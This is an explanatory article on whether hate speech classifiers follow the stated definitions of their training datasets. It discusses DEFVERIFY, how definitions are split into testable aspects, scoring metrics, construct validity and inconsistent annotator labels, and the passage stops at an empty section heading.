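# Testing Whether a Content Moderation Classifier Follows Its Dataset's Stated Definition

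## What a labelling definition is and how moderation classifiers are scored

A content moderation classifier is a program that assigns a label to a post, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use these programs to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse circulates online. Developers usually build one with machine learning. People label thousands of example posts, and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs resemble those labels.

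Researchers who release a labelled dataset usually publish a description of what each label should cover, called the dataset's stated definition. It may be a single paragraph. The annotation guidelines, which are the detailed instructions for the people who label the data, are often longer, and many teams never publish them. People choosing a dataset or a ready-made classifier therefore tend to rely on the stated definition and assume that a model trained on the data will apply it. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) tested that assumption on six hate speech datasets and found that it often fails.

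### From a written definition to a trained model

Many human decisions lie between the definition and the classifier. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, counts seven, from the wording of the definition to the rule for merging annotators' votes. For example, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from merely offensive language in what is now a much-used collection of tweets. Their definition of hate speech covers language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the speaker intends as derogatory, humiliating or insulting to the group's members. It excludes some uses of highly offensive words, such as in quoted rap lyrics.

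A definition can fall short by leaving cases undecided. This one lists no target groups, so it does not settle whether an insult to men counts. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hate Speech Criteria* that annotators fill such gaps with their own views, which the model then learns.

For guidelines, Davidson's team gave its annotators the definition and a paragraph of further explanation, and told them to consider the context of each tweet, since an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The paper describes that paragraph but does not reproduce it. Such omissions are common. Only one of the six datasets in *DEFVERIFY* came with public guidelines that Khurana and colleagues could use.

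The team then needs posts to label. Hate speech is rare, so a team that samples at random must pay to label many posts that aren't hateful. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from one day in 2022 and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, 25,000 random tweets would contain about 175 hateful ones. Davidson's team instead took a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term from those users' timelines. This biases the sample, because a tweet that attacks a group in ordinary vocabulary could enter the dataset only if it happened to contain one of the few harmless words on the list, such as "bird".

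At least three paid crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the majority label was used. This produced 24,802 labelled tweets, of which about 5% were hate speech, 76% offensive and 17% neither. Workers unanimously labelled only 1.3% of tweets as hate speech, so at least one worker disagreed on most of the tweets in the hate class. Labelling introduces annotation bias when annotators follow a habit of their own instead of the definition. For example, Davidson's team noticed that annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive.

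Finally, an algorithm fits a model to the labels. Davidson's team used logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each feature of a tweet (mostly single words and short word sequences) and adds the weights up. The algorithm doesn't use the definition. It favours any pattern that reproduces the labels, including patterns unrelated to hate.

The clearest example comes from another dataset, described in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for 17 terms and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found that many of these tweets were about women as football commentators, and that "football" and "sport" appeared almost only in the abusive ones. They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football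 or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but manual inspection found that at most 5% were abusive.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

To score a classifier, developers set aside part of the dataset before training. The annotators who labelled the training data also labelled this held-out test set, and the score measures how often the classifier reproduces their labels. Suppose annotators labelled 60 of 1,000 held-out posts hateful. The classifier flags 70 posts, including 40 of those 60.

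| | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label: hateful | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Label: not hateful | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the output matches the label, here (40 + 910) / 1,000, or 95.0%. That is only one percentage point higher than the 94.0% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

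Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful, which is 40 / 70, or 57.1%. Recall is the share of posts labelled hateful that the classifier flags, which is 40 / 60, or 66.7%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. For the hateful class, F1 is 61.5%. For the other class, precision is 910 / 930 and recall is 910 / 940, so F1 is 97.3%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, about 79.4%. Because both classes count equally, the program that never flags anything drops to about 48.5%.

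The choice of average can change the reported F1 considerably. Davidson's team reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 for hate speech, which give an F1 of about 0.51 for that class. Even perfect scores on the other two classes would give a macro F1 of only 0.84, so the 0.90 must be an average that gives more weight to the larger classes. The team also trained its final model on the entire dataset, so it is unclear whether the scores describe performance on unseen tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, later trained a simpler model on 80% of the same data and tested it on the rest. F1 was 0.92 for offensive tweets, 0.87 for neither and 0.40 for hate speech, for a macro F1 of 0.73.

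A held-out set guards against a model that has merely memorised its training posts, but not against flaws that the training and test posts share. In the Waseem and Hovy data, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, points out that tweets by both users appear in the training and test sets. A model can therefore score well by recognising those two users' writing styles.

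Classifiers score much lower on a random sample of real posts than on academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, and found a mean of 40% on academic datasets against 9.4% on their random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision tends to fall as hateful posts get rarer, even if the classifier is no worse at telling the classes apart. But about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each language or country sample were offensive but not hateful, so the classifiers were also confusing two categories that the annotation guidelines keep separate.

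### Four questions about the same classifier

All of these scores treat the dataset's label as the truth. "Correctly flagged" in the table means "flagged as the annotators would have it". Four separate questions are in play:

1. Does the model match the labels?
2. Do the labels match the stated definition?
3. Does the model match the stated definition?
4. Is the definition a good one?

A held-out test measures only whether the classifier's output matches the dataset's labels. Definition agreement is a separate measure of whether the classifier follows the stated definition. It is the share of items on which the classifier's output equals the label that the definition requires.

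The accuracy score and an audit of the labels are not enough to work out definition agreement. In the table, the classifier disagrees with the labels on 50 of 1,000 posts, so its accuracy is 95.0%. Suppose a careful auditor compares all 1,000 labels with the definition and finds 50 wrong. If these are the same 50 posts, the classifier was right by the definition every time, because there are only two labels to choose from, and definition agreement is 100%. If the two sets of 50 don't overlap, the classifier is wrong by the definition on 100 posts, and definition agreement is 90%. The lower figure is more likely when annotators err in a consistent way, because training teaches the model to repeat their errors.

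Whether a definition is good depends on its purpose. *Hate Speech Criteria*, by Khurana and colleagues, observes that a platform that wants a pleasant environment may choose a broad definition, while a system that supports law enforcement needs a narrow one. Definition agreement doesn't measure whether the definition suits its purpose, so a classifier can follow a bad definition perfectly.

### Annotator agreement, fairness and spelling

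Dataset papers usually report how often annotators agreed. Waseem and Hovy give a kappa of 0.84, where kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. High agreement shows that the annotators shared a reading of the task, but that reading may differ from the definition. If the definition counts insults to women as hateful and all three annotators regard them as mere rudeness, they will agree perfectly on those posts and mislabel every one. Raw percentages can also mislead when one class is rare. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in *HateDay*, but so few of the tweets were hateful that this figure mostly reflects agreement on the others.

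Fairness tests compare how a classifier treats different groups of people. In the 2019 paper, Davidson and colleagues ran a model trained on the 2017 dataset on two sets of tweets, one from users whose language resembled African-American English and one from users whose language resembled that of white Americans. The model classified 4.9% of the first set and 1.9% of the second as hate speech. The researchers had no hate speech labels for these tweets, so the comparison cannot show which individual decisions were wrong. But the gap is consistent with a failure to apply the 2017 definition, which excludes some everyday uses of a slur among African Americans. Equal rates would not show that a classifier follows the definition, because it could still flag the wrong tweets in each set.

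Robustness to misspelling is separate from following a definition. Replacing a letter in "I hate [group]" with a digit changes neither the meaning nor the label that any definition requires. A classifier that misses the altered version may have learned the right concept but failed to recognise the word. Khurana and colleagues removed spelling tests from their evaluation in *DEFVERIFY* because they wanted to know which parts of a definition a model had learned.

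### Construct validity

In social science, construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and have to infer from things they can observe, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to the study of computational systems, on the grounds that computer scientists mostly test prediction on unseen data and seldom test whether they are predicting the right thing.

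One of their examples comes from American health care, where several models selected patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care, as a proxy for need. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. A model like this can predict cost very accurately on new patients. The fault lies in using cost to measure need, which a held-out test doesn't check.

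In moderation, the construct is hate speech as the stated definition describes it. The labels are one measurement of it, and the classifier's output is a second, which developers built to imitate the first. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, three of which apply directly here. Content validity concerns whether a measurement captures the whole substance of the construct and nothing irrelevant to it. Discriminant validity concerns whether it has accidentally picked up some other construct, as the football classifier had. Convergent validity concerns whether it correlates with other measurements of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measurement gives a false sense of security. A held-out score measures agreement with the labels, so this warning applies when nobody has compared the labels with the definition.

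Hate speech is also a contested construct, which people understand in several incompatible ways. Some traditions in measurement theory would require one agreed meaning before a measurement could be called valid. Jacobs and Wallach say only that researchers should state which understanding they are measuring. A published definition can do this if it is specific enough to determine a label.

### Definitions in the labels and definitions in the prompt

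In the setup described so far, the definition reaches the classifier only through its training labels. The models in *DEFVERIFY* work this way. They take only the post as input, so rewriting the definition would not change their outputs until someone relabelled the data and retrained them.

A guard model is a language model that classifies content as allowed or not, often with a written policy in its prompt next to the post. The policy then serves as the stated definition, and an operator can edit it without retraining the model. Khurana and colleagues left prompted language models out of their tests, partly because the models' training data is often unknown and may contain the test items.

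Tonneau and colleagues compared trained classifiers with general-purpose language models prompted to detect hate speech. Averaged over all test sets, average precision was 41.1% for the best openly available trained classifiers and 32.4% for Aya 23, one of the two prompted models. Both prompted models were small and released in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current guard models. It also measures agreement with labels, so it doesn't show which type of model follows a written definition more closely.

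A language model with the policy in its prompt may still apply a general notion of hate speech that it learned during training, regardless of the policy. An evaluator can check for this by editing the policy and running the same posts again. A classifier that takes only the post as input has no policy text to edit, so the evaluator has to infer what it learned from its outputs on carefully chosen posts.

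## Turning a written definition into testable parts

A definition of hate speech combines several choices, and a single post usually tests only one or two of them. "Men are useless" can show whether a classifier treats men as a possible target, but not how it handles calls for violence. An evaluator therefore has to split the definition into aspects, the separate choices that determine a post's label.

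### Five aspects of a hate speech definition

In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana and colleagues drew on law and social science to list five such choices. They don't recommend any one definition. They call an option "standard" if most existing definitions and laws share it, and "optional" if only some do.

The most obvious part of a definition to test is which groups it protects. A system based on Belgian law would treat both "[religious group] are disgusting" and "people who speak [language] are disgusting" as attacks on a protected group. A system based on Dutch law would treat only the first that way, because the Dutch provisions don't list language.

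Dominance is the question of whether socially privileged groups can be targets. "Women are useless" and "men are useless" get the same label if the definition covers dominant groups, and different labels if it doesn't. The argument for excluding dominant groups is that abuse tends to do more damage to people with less power. A definition can also count abuse of a dominant group only under stricter conditions, so that "men are useless" would be acceptable but "someone should beat up all the men here" would be hateful.

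The perpetrator aspect concerns who is speaking. Suppose a member of a group writes "we [slur]s are always late" and an outsider writes "you [slur]s are always late". Under a definition that exempts people who have reclaimed a slur for their own group, only the outsider's post is hateful, while one that ignores the speaker treats both posts alike. Definitions can also be stricter with powerful speakers, such as the head of a technology company who belittles female engineers, or more lenient with artists and politicians. None of these options is standard, because researchers often have only the text.

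The fourth aspect is the type of negative reference to the group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening but doesn't refer to a group, even if the person addressed belongs to one. "They should lock you up, [slur]!" connects the threat to group membership. Khurana and colleagues accept three kinds of connection: a slur, a stereotype, or a group characteristic, which includes the group's name. *Hate Speech Criteria* treats all three as standard, but *DEFVERIFY* allows for definitions restricted to slurs. Under such a definition, "they should lock you up, like all [group]" would not count.

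The last part is the possible consequence of a post. The post only has to be capable of causing the effect, and nobody has to prove that it did. Inciting violence or hatred is a standard part of the definition, while inciting discrimination and insulting a group are optional. "Someone should beat up [group]" is hateful under almost any definition, but "[group] have terrible taste in shoes" is hateful only if the definition covers group insults.

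The aspects can depend on each other. As a worked example, Khurana and colleagues turned Dutch hate speech law into a definition. Under it, insulting a group counts if the insult concerns race, religion or philosophy of life, sexual orientation or disability, but not if it concerns gender. They then wrote the definition as questions for annotators to answer in order:

1. Does the target belong to a listed group?
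2. Does the text refer to that group through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur?
3. Does the text incite violence, hatred or discrimination, or insult the group?
4. If it only insults the group, does the insult concern something other than gender?

A post isn't hate speech if the answer to any question is "no", and it is hate speech if question 3 identifies incitement. Under these rules, "[religious group] are stupid" is hateful and "women are stupid" is not, but "nobody should hire women" is hateful because it incites discrimination. Annotators still have to judge what counts as incitement, but they no longer have to decide which groups deserve protection.

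Bhandari used the same five choices to sketch a definition for a hypothetical dataset about hate against sexual minorities. The definition excludes dominant groups and leaves out the speaker.

### Included, excluded or unmentioned

*DEFVERIFY* applies this scheme to existing definitions. Khurana and colleagues dropped the perpetrator aspect because neither the datasets nor the test posts record who is speaking. Each definition gets nine marks across the other four aspects: one for target groups, one for dominant groups, three for the kinds of reference and four for the kinds of consequence. Each mark is "included", "excluded" or "unmentioned". A model should flag hateful posts that show an included aspect, but not posts that qualify only through an excluded one.

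A published definition may settle little, as the one by Davidson and colleagues shows. Khurana and colleagues mark three criteria as included in it: inciting hate, because it mentions hatred; group insult, because it mentions insults; and violence, because it says that hate speech may threaten or incite violence in extreme cases. The six they mark as unmentioned are specific target groups, dominance, discrimination, stereotypes, group characteristics and slurs.

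Translating the definition into marks changes it in two ways. First, the scheme has a mark for inciting hatred but none for expressing it, as someone does who writes "I can't stand [group]" without urging anyone to share the hostility. Second, and more seriously, the marks leave out the exclusion of some uses of offensive words, which Davidson and colleagues called "crucial for any usable hate speech detection system". Whether the exclusion applies depends on the speaker and the situation, as when teenagers use homophobic insults while playing video games. It therefore belongs largely to the perpetrator aspect, which *DEFVERIFY* dropped, so slurs are marked "unmentioned" even though the definition discusses them at some length.

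The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset has a much fuller definition. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, asked trained annotators to write posts over four rounds, many of them designed to trick a classifier. The core of the definition is one sentence borrowed from a 2012 paper, which describes hate as abusive speech aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender. Vidgen and colleagues then list five types:

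- derogation, which explicitly attacks, demeans or insults a group
- animosity, which is implicit or subtle abuse
- threatening language, which includes encouraging harm
- support for hateful actions, organisations or people
- dehumanisation, which treats people as less than human.

The target can be any vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against group. Annotators received a list of 29 example identities. Vidgen and colleagues excluded men, white people and heterosexuals as targets.

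*DEFVERIFY* therefore marks target groups as included and dominant groups as excluded. It marks violence as included because the description mentions threatening language, and group insults because it mentions derogation. Inciting hate and all three kinds of reference are also marked as included, and only discrimination is marked as unmentioned. The marks for slurs and stereotypes are presumably based on the dataset's public annotation guidelines, since the paper's own description doesn't name either.

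The Vidgen definition requires "men are useless" to be labelled not hateful. Davidson's definition allows either label, so only a model trained on the Vidgen data can violate its dataset's definition by labelling the post hateful.

Even this fuller definition doesn't completely match the nine marks. None of them records whether abuse is implicit, although Vidgen and colleagues classed 3,439 of the 15,065 hateful entries with a recorded type as animosity. A test built from the marks therefore can't isolate implicit abuse.

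### The six datasets

The other four definitions differ in form as well as content. Waseem and Hovy published a list of 11 criteria, such as using a sexist or racial slur or negatively stereotyping a minority. A slur alone satisfies that list but not Davidson's definition, so a tweet quoting a rap lyric that contains one could require different labels under the two. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus draws on United States hate crime law and explicitly includes "power-dominant groups". Its developers scored each comment, and Khurana and colleagues used the developers' threshold to convert the scores into two classes. Founta and colleagues (2018) repeat Davidson's central sentence almost word for word, add a list of attributes such as race and disability, and omit the sentence about violence. For HateXplain, the *DEFVERIFY* decomposition uses only a table of target groups.

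In the table below, "in" means included, "out" means excluded and "?" means unmentioned.

| | Dynamically Generated | Waseem and Hovy | Measuring Hate Speech | Davidson | Founta | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 41,255 | 16,914 | 39,565 | 24,802 | 99,996 | 20,148 |
| Hateful items | 54% | 31.7% | 26.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 29.5% |
| Target groups | in | in | in | ? | in | in |
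| Dominant groups | out | out | in | ? | ? | in |
| Incites discrimination | ? | ? | in | ? | ? | ? |
| Incites violence | in | in | in | in | ? | ? |
| Incites hate | in | in | in | in | in | ? |
| Group insult | in | in | ? | in | in | ? |
| Stereotype | in | in | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Group characteristic | in | in | in | ? | ? | ? |
| Slur | in | in | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The share for Waseem and Hovy combines racist and sexist tweets. Davidson's 5.8% comes from the released data file and differs slightly from the 5% in the original paper.

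Of the 54 marks, 28 are "in", 24 are "?" and only two, both concerning dominant groups, are "out". The marks are therefore much more useful for detecting under-inclusion, where a model misses content the definition covers, than over-inclusion, where it flags content the definition leaves out.

### The cost of an unmentioned aspect

Khurana and colleagues set no expectation for an aspect that a definition doesn't mention. Neither label would violate the definition, and the reason for the gap is often unclear. Its writers may have left the aspect open on purpose, overlooked it, or thought it too obvious to state. The dataset may also contain few relevant examples.

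It is fair not to score these aspects, but the test is then weakest where the definition is vaguest. Seven of HateXplain's nine marks are "?", so a model trained on it has few ways to fail. Ranking the six datasets by number of failures would therefore favor vague definitions. Definition agreement has the same limitation, because an evaluator can calculate it only for posts whose label the definition settles. A score of 90% could cover a wide range of posts for one dataset and a narrow range for another.

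The missing expectations also matter to anyone who deploys the classifier. A platform that relies on the definition cannot predict whether a model trained on Davidson's data will flag insults to men.

### Inferences behind the marks

Some of the expectations in *DEFVERIFY* come from assumptions rather than from the definitions. The broadest assumption is that all six definitions intend hate speech to refer explicitly to a group. Most of them don't clearly require this, but Khurana and colleagues assume it because it separates hate speech from other toxic language. They therefore expect every model to do well on group characteristics, including the three whose datasets have a "?" in that row. The requirement comes from *Hate Speech Criteria*, so *DEFVERIFY* partly tests models against its designers' own view of hate speech. This probably does little harm in practice, because an attack that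 names a covered group is a clear case under any of these definitions.

Whether HateXplain includes dominant groups is less certain. Khurana and colleagues reasonably infer that it does, because its table of targets lists men, Caucasians and heterosexuals. But the table doesn't define when an insult to one of these groups becomes hateful. Annotators could have labelled most insults to men as merely offensive, a separate class in HateXplain, without contradicting the table.

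For the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the team expects models to recognise hate based on religion and nationality as well as race and gender. It bases this partly on its observations of the data. The published criteria offer some support, since they mention xenophobia and give "#BanIslam" as an example of a problematic hashtag. Using the data to interpret the definition weakens a test meant to compare the model with the definition, because if annotators consistently departed from the definition, the team could mistake their departures for what the definition requires.

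The table also conflicts with Khurana and colleagues' assumption that any hateful statement that can lead to discrimination is a group insult. Under that assumption, a definition that covers group insults also covers such statements. Yet four of the six datasets have "in" for group insult and "?" for discrimination.

The table also contradicts the appendix to *DEFVERIFY* on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The table doesn't mention slurs or stereotypes, but the appendix states that the model should capture both, so whether a model that misses them has failed depends on which version a reader uses. The passages that the appendix quotes from the original paper favour the table, because they discuss dehumanisation and calls for violence but don't name slurs or stereotypes.

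A second person working independently might have caught this. Khurana and colleagues describe the decomposition as manual and report neither a second decomposer nor an agreement figure. A second person might also have caught other slips. The decomposed version of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's definition drops religion from the original list of protected groups and adds age. The main table also gives the corpus as 26.2% hateful and 78.8% not hateful, which adds up to 105%. The appendix gives the second figure as 73.8%.

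The closest thing to a repeat of the *DEFVERIFY* table is an earlier one in *Hate Speech Criteria*, which covers four of the same datasets. The two tables agree closely on Davidson, Founta and HateXplain. For Waseem and Hovy, *Hate Speech Criteria* lists only stereotypes and slurs as explicit references, while *DEFVERIFY* also lists group characteristics. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the comparison checks their consistency over time rather than providing an independent replication.

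### Later ways of splitting definitions

Two other teams have split up far more definitions. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 from laws, platform policies, Wikipedia, dictionaries and research papers, and sorted their parts into targets, intentions and acts. Three annotators then marked each part as present or absent in every definition.

To limit personal judgement, the annotators marked a part as present only if the definition contained a word with the same root. "Abusive" counts as abuse, but "hurt" doesn't count as harm. Even so, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. The researchers found that most disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a part, and they kept every part that any annotator had marked. The *DEFVERIFY* scheme has far fewer parts to overlook, but it requires more interpretation, so two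 people might still mark the same definition differently.

The word rule is limited for testing because it records only presence or absence, so it can fail to distinguish what a definition excludes from what it doesn't mention. Taken literally, it would even mark religion as present in a definition that explicitly excludes attacks on religion.

In the collection, 17 of 30 research papers borrowed their definitions from another paper, a law or a platform policy. Korre and colleagues examine one dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets whose developers used a definition from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. That definition covers gender and sexual orientation, but the legal definitions Korre and colleagues collected from Syria, Jordan and Israel do not.

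The team also gave three small language models different definitions and told them to label 500 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection from the social network Gab, using only the definition provided. Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.67 with the corpus's own definition and 0.78 with a longer one from Wikipedia. If the labels followed the corpus's definition and the model followed its prompt, that definition should have scored best. The result suggests that either the labels or the model, or both, did not, but it can't show which.

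*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) derives 14 elements from 20 definitions. Only three of the elements overlap with *Hate Speech Criteria*. Four elements form the core of a definition: the form of communication, the target, the hostile content, and the attributes that motivate the hostility. Four more add detail to that core, such as a list of attributes. The remaining six include exceptions and implicit hate speech, which have no mark in *DEFVERIFY*, but none of the 14 elements covers dominance or the speaker.

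The results of this scheme also depend on which text is treated as the definition. For the Davidson dataset, Melis and colleagues used only the central sentence. Their table therefore lists no exceptions or possible consequences, although the next sentences in the original paper discuss offensive language that doesn't count and incitement to violence. For the Vidgen dataset, they used only the sentence borrowed from the 2012 paper, which left out the exclusion of men and white people. They also seem to have marked that sentence inconsistently, because it has the element for motivating attributes in the Vidgen row but not in the row for the 2012 paper.

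Melis and colleagues then built new definitions by combining fixed phrases, one for each element, and put them in the prompts of three small language models. One test used HateCheck, a set of short constructed posts grouped by type. The effect of adding a definition varied by model. Flan-T5's macro F1 rose from 72.2% to as much as 76.3%, while Llama 3 scored 84.8% with no definition and at most 80.1% with one, possibly because its training data included HateCheck. Individual elements sometimes had the intended effect. Mistral's error rate on non-hateful posts that resemble hate speech was 34.8% with no definition and 23.3% with one that included a sentence about exceptions. That definition contained other elements too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the exceptions sentence.

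## Why a high overall score can hide a mismatch with the definition

A classifier can fail one aspect of a definition completely and still score well on a held-out test. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Annotators can depart from the stated definition in a consistent way, for example by labelling nearly every insult to one group as harmless.
2. The held-out posts contain the same departures as the training posts, because the same people labelled both.
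3. An overall score counts every post equally, so an aspect that few posts show has little effect on it.

If the training and test labels contain the same errors, a classifier scores higher by repeating them, which hides its failure to follow the definition. Even if every label is correct, an overall score averages across all the test examples and can hide failures on some of them. This reasoning shows only that a high score can hide a mismatch, but Khurana and colleagues found in *DEFVERIFY* that, for most of their six datasets, the trained models did miss aspects that the definition states explicitly.

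### Labelling by a rule or by personal opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one set of rules even if they disagree with it. A platform that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey, which is what a researcher needs to study how people differ in what they find hateful.

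The choice also affects how to interpret disagreement between annotators. If they were supposed to follow rules, someone misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. If they were supposed to give opinions, the disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion, which a majority vote discards.

Röttger and colleagues rated 11 English datasets of abusive language by this distinction. They considered the Dynamically Generated dataset strongly prescriptive and Founta's moderately so. The datasets by Davidson's team and by Waseem and Hovy, both widely used, were the only two that fitted neither approach clearly. One of Waseem and Hovy's criteria, for instance, depends on whether a hashtag is "problematic". The ratings are Röttger and colleagues' own judgement, and two of the four had helped to build datasets on the list.

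The team also tested how much a written definition changes how annotators label posts. It randomly divided 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions. Another received a short definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or targets members of the group for belonging to it. The third received detailed guidelines. The table below gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

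| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed on. This suggests that people given only a short definition mostly rely on their own views. Many published definitions of hate speech are about as short as this one.

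The low figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical dataset, because Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one. The experiment also measured agreement between annotators, not agreement with the definition. But if a definition determines the correct label for a tweet and two annotators label it differently, one of them must be wrong.

In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana and colleagues point out that most of the English datasets they surveyed are meant for training yes-or-no classifiers. Prescriptive annotation would suit that purpose, but many of the definitions are loose enough that annotators can label by their own opinions. Bhandari gives the example of a platform that wants to detect only explicit hate. It cannot rely on opinion-based labels, because some annotators will have marked implicit hate as well.

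### Asking about features or about the rule

Even when a rule is clear, the labels can depend on how annotators are asked the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

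Crowdworkers then judged 2,000 images or comments per rule in one of two ways. Some saw only the three features and marked which were present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if they marked at least one. Others saw the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

In all four settings, the feature questions produced more violations, although both procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. The gap remained when the researchers told the feature group what the judgement was for, such as whether a comment was respectful.

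The evidence is weakest for text. The researchers also tested each item separately and found a significant difference between the two conditions for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Their threshold allows false alarms on up to 5% of items, so the 3.5% doesn't show that the wording of the question changed how any particular comment was judged. The average gap for comments is small, but the statistical evidence for it is much stronger.

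These errors, if they are errors, are mostly in one direction, which the argument depends on. But it isn't obvious whether direct judgement or feature questions are the right procedure. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as correct. Khurana and colleagues' ordered questions, derived from Dutch law, are closer to the feature questions, because the label follows from answers about the parts. An evaluator who derives labels this way may apply a stricter standard than the original annotators did, and would then count some of the difference as a failure to follow the definition.

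### Identical tweets with different labels

An evaluator usually has to interpret a definition before calling a label wrong. Duplicates are an exception, because identical texts must get the same label if the definition depends only on the text.

Founta and colleagues had crowdworkers label tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal for the dataset in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018). Awal, Cao and colleagues found in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) that more than 10% of these tweets are retweets and that most of the retweets have inconsistent labels. In one of them, the writer uses a swear word while arguing that trans boys should play trans boys, and one copy is labeled "hate" and another "normal".

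In *Using Transfer-based Language Models to Detect Hateful and Offensive Language Online*, Isaksen and Gambäck (2020) found four copies of another text in the same dataset, a report that an ISIS message insulted Donald Trump. Annotators labelled two copies hateful and two abusive, so at least two of the labels are wrong under any definition that considers only the text. A classifier that reads only the text must give all four copies the same label, so it can match at most two of the annotators' labels.

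Awal and colleagues also looked for inconsistent labels among tweets that are merely similar. They trained five classifiers on each of three datasets and collected the tweets that at least three of the five got wrong. For each one, they found the tweet in the same dataset that shared the most distinctive words with it. In the Davidson data, 934 of the collected tweets were labelled as hate speech, and for 760 of those, the most similar tweet was labelled "offensive".

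This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 77% of the tweets in that dataset are labeled "offensive", so the nearest match for almost any tweet is likely to have that label too. Shared words are also a crude guide to meaning, since by that measure "you are such a [insult]" and "don't be such a [insult]" are nearly the same.

The exact duplicates prove that labels are inconsistent, but not that the errors are systematic. Awal and colleagues suspect that different annotators labelled different copies. If so, many of these errors may be close to random, which affects how much harm they do.

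### One word for different things

A classifier can depart from a user's definition even if the annotators made no mistakes, because datasets define the same word differently. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compare the definitions of six English datasets. In HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, only hate speech can be "aggressive", which can include resentment of privileges that immigrants supposedly receive from the government. In TRAC, a collection of Facebook posts, aggression doesn't have to concern a group, and it includes indirect attacks such as insincere politeness. An insult between two football fans could therefore be aggressive in TRAC but not in HatEval.

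Fortuna and colleagues then ran Google's Perspective classifier on the six datasets. Its toxicity score separated hate speech from harmless posts better in the Davidson data than in HatEval, and did even worse on a large set of Wikipedia comments. They conclude that each dataset has "its own flavor of hate speech". Different definitions probably explain only part of the variation, because the datasets also differ in source, topic and share of hateful posts, and F1 tends to fall when the positive class is rare.

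The Wikipedia comments also contain errors that an evaluator can find just by comparing each comment's labels. Under the dataset's scheme, obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate are all types of toxicity, so any comment with one of those labels should also be labelled "toxic". Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats without the "toxic" label. That is a tiny share of 159,571 comments, but the check catches only labels that contradict each other, so it would miss an insult that annotators consistently labelled as harmless.

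### Held-out posts with the same errors

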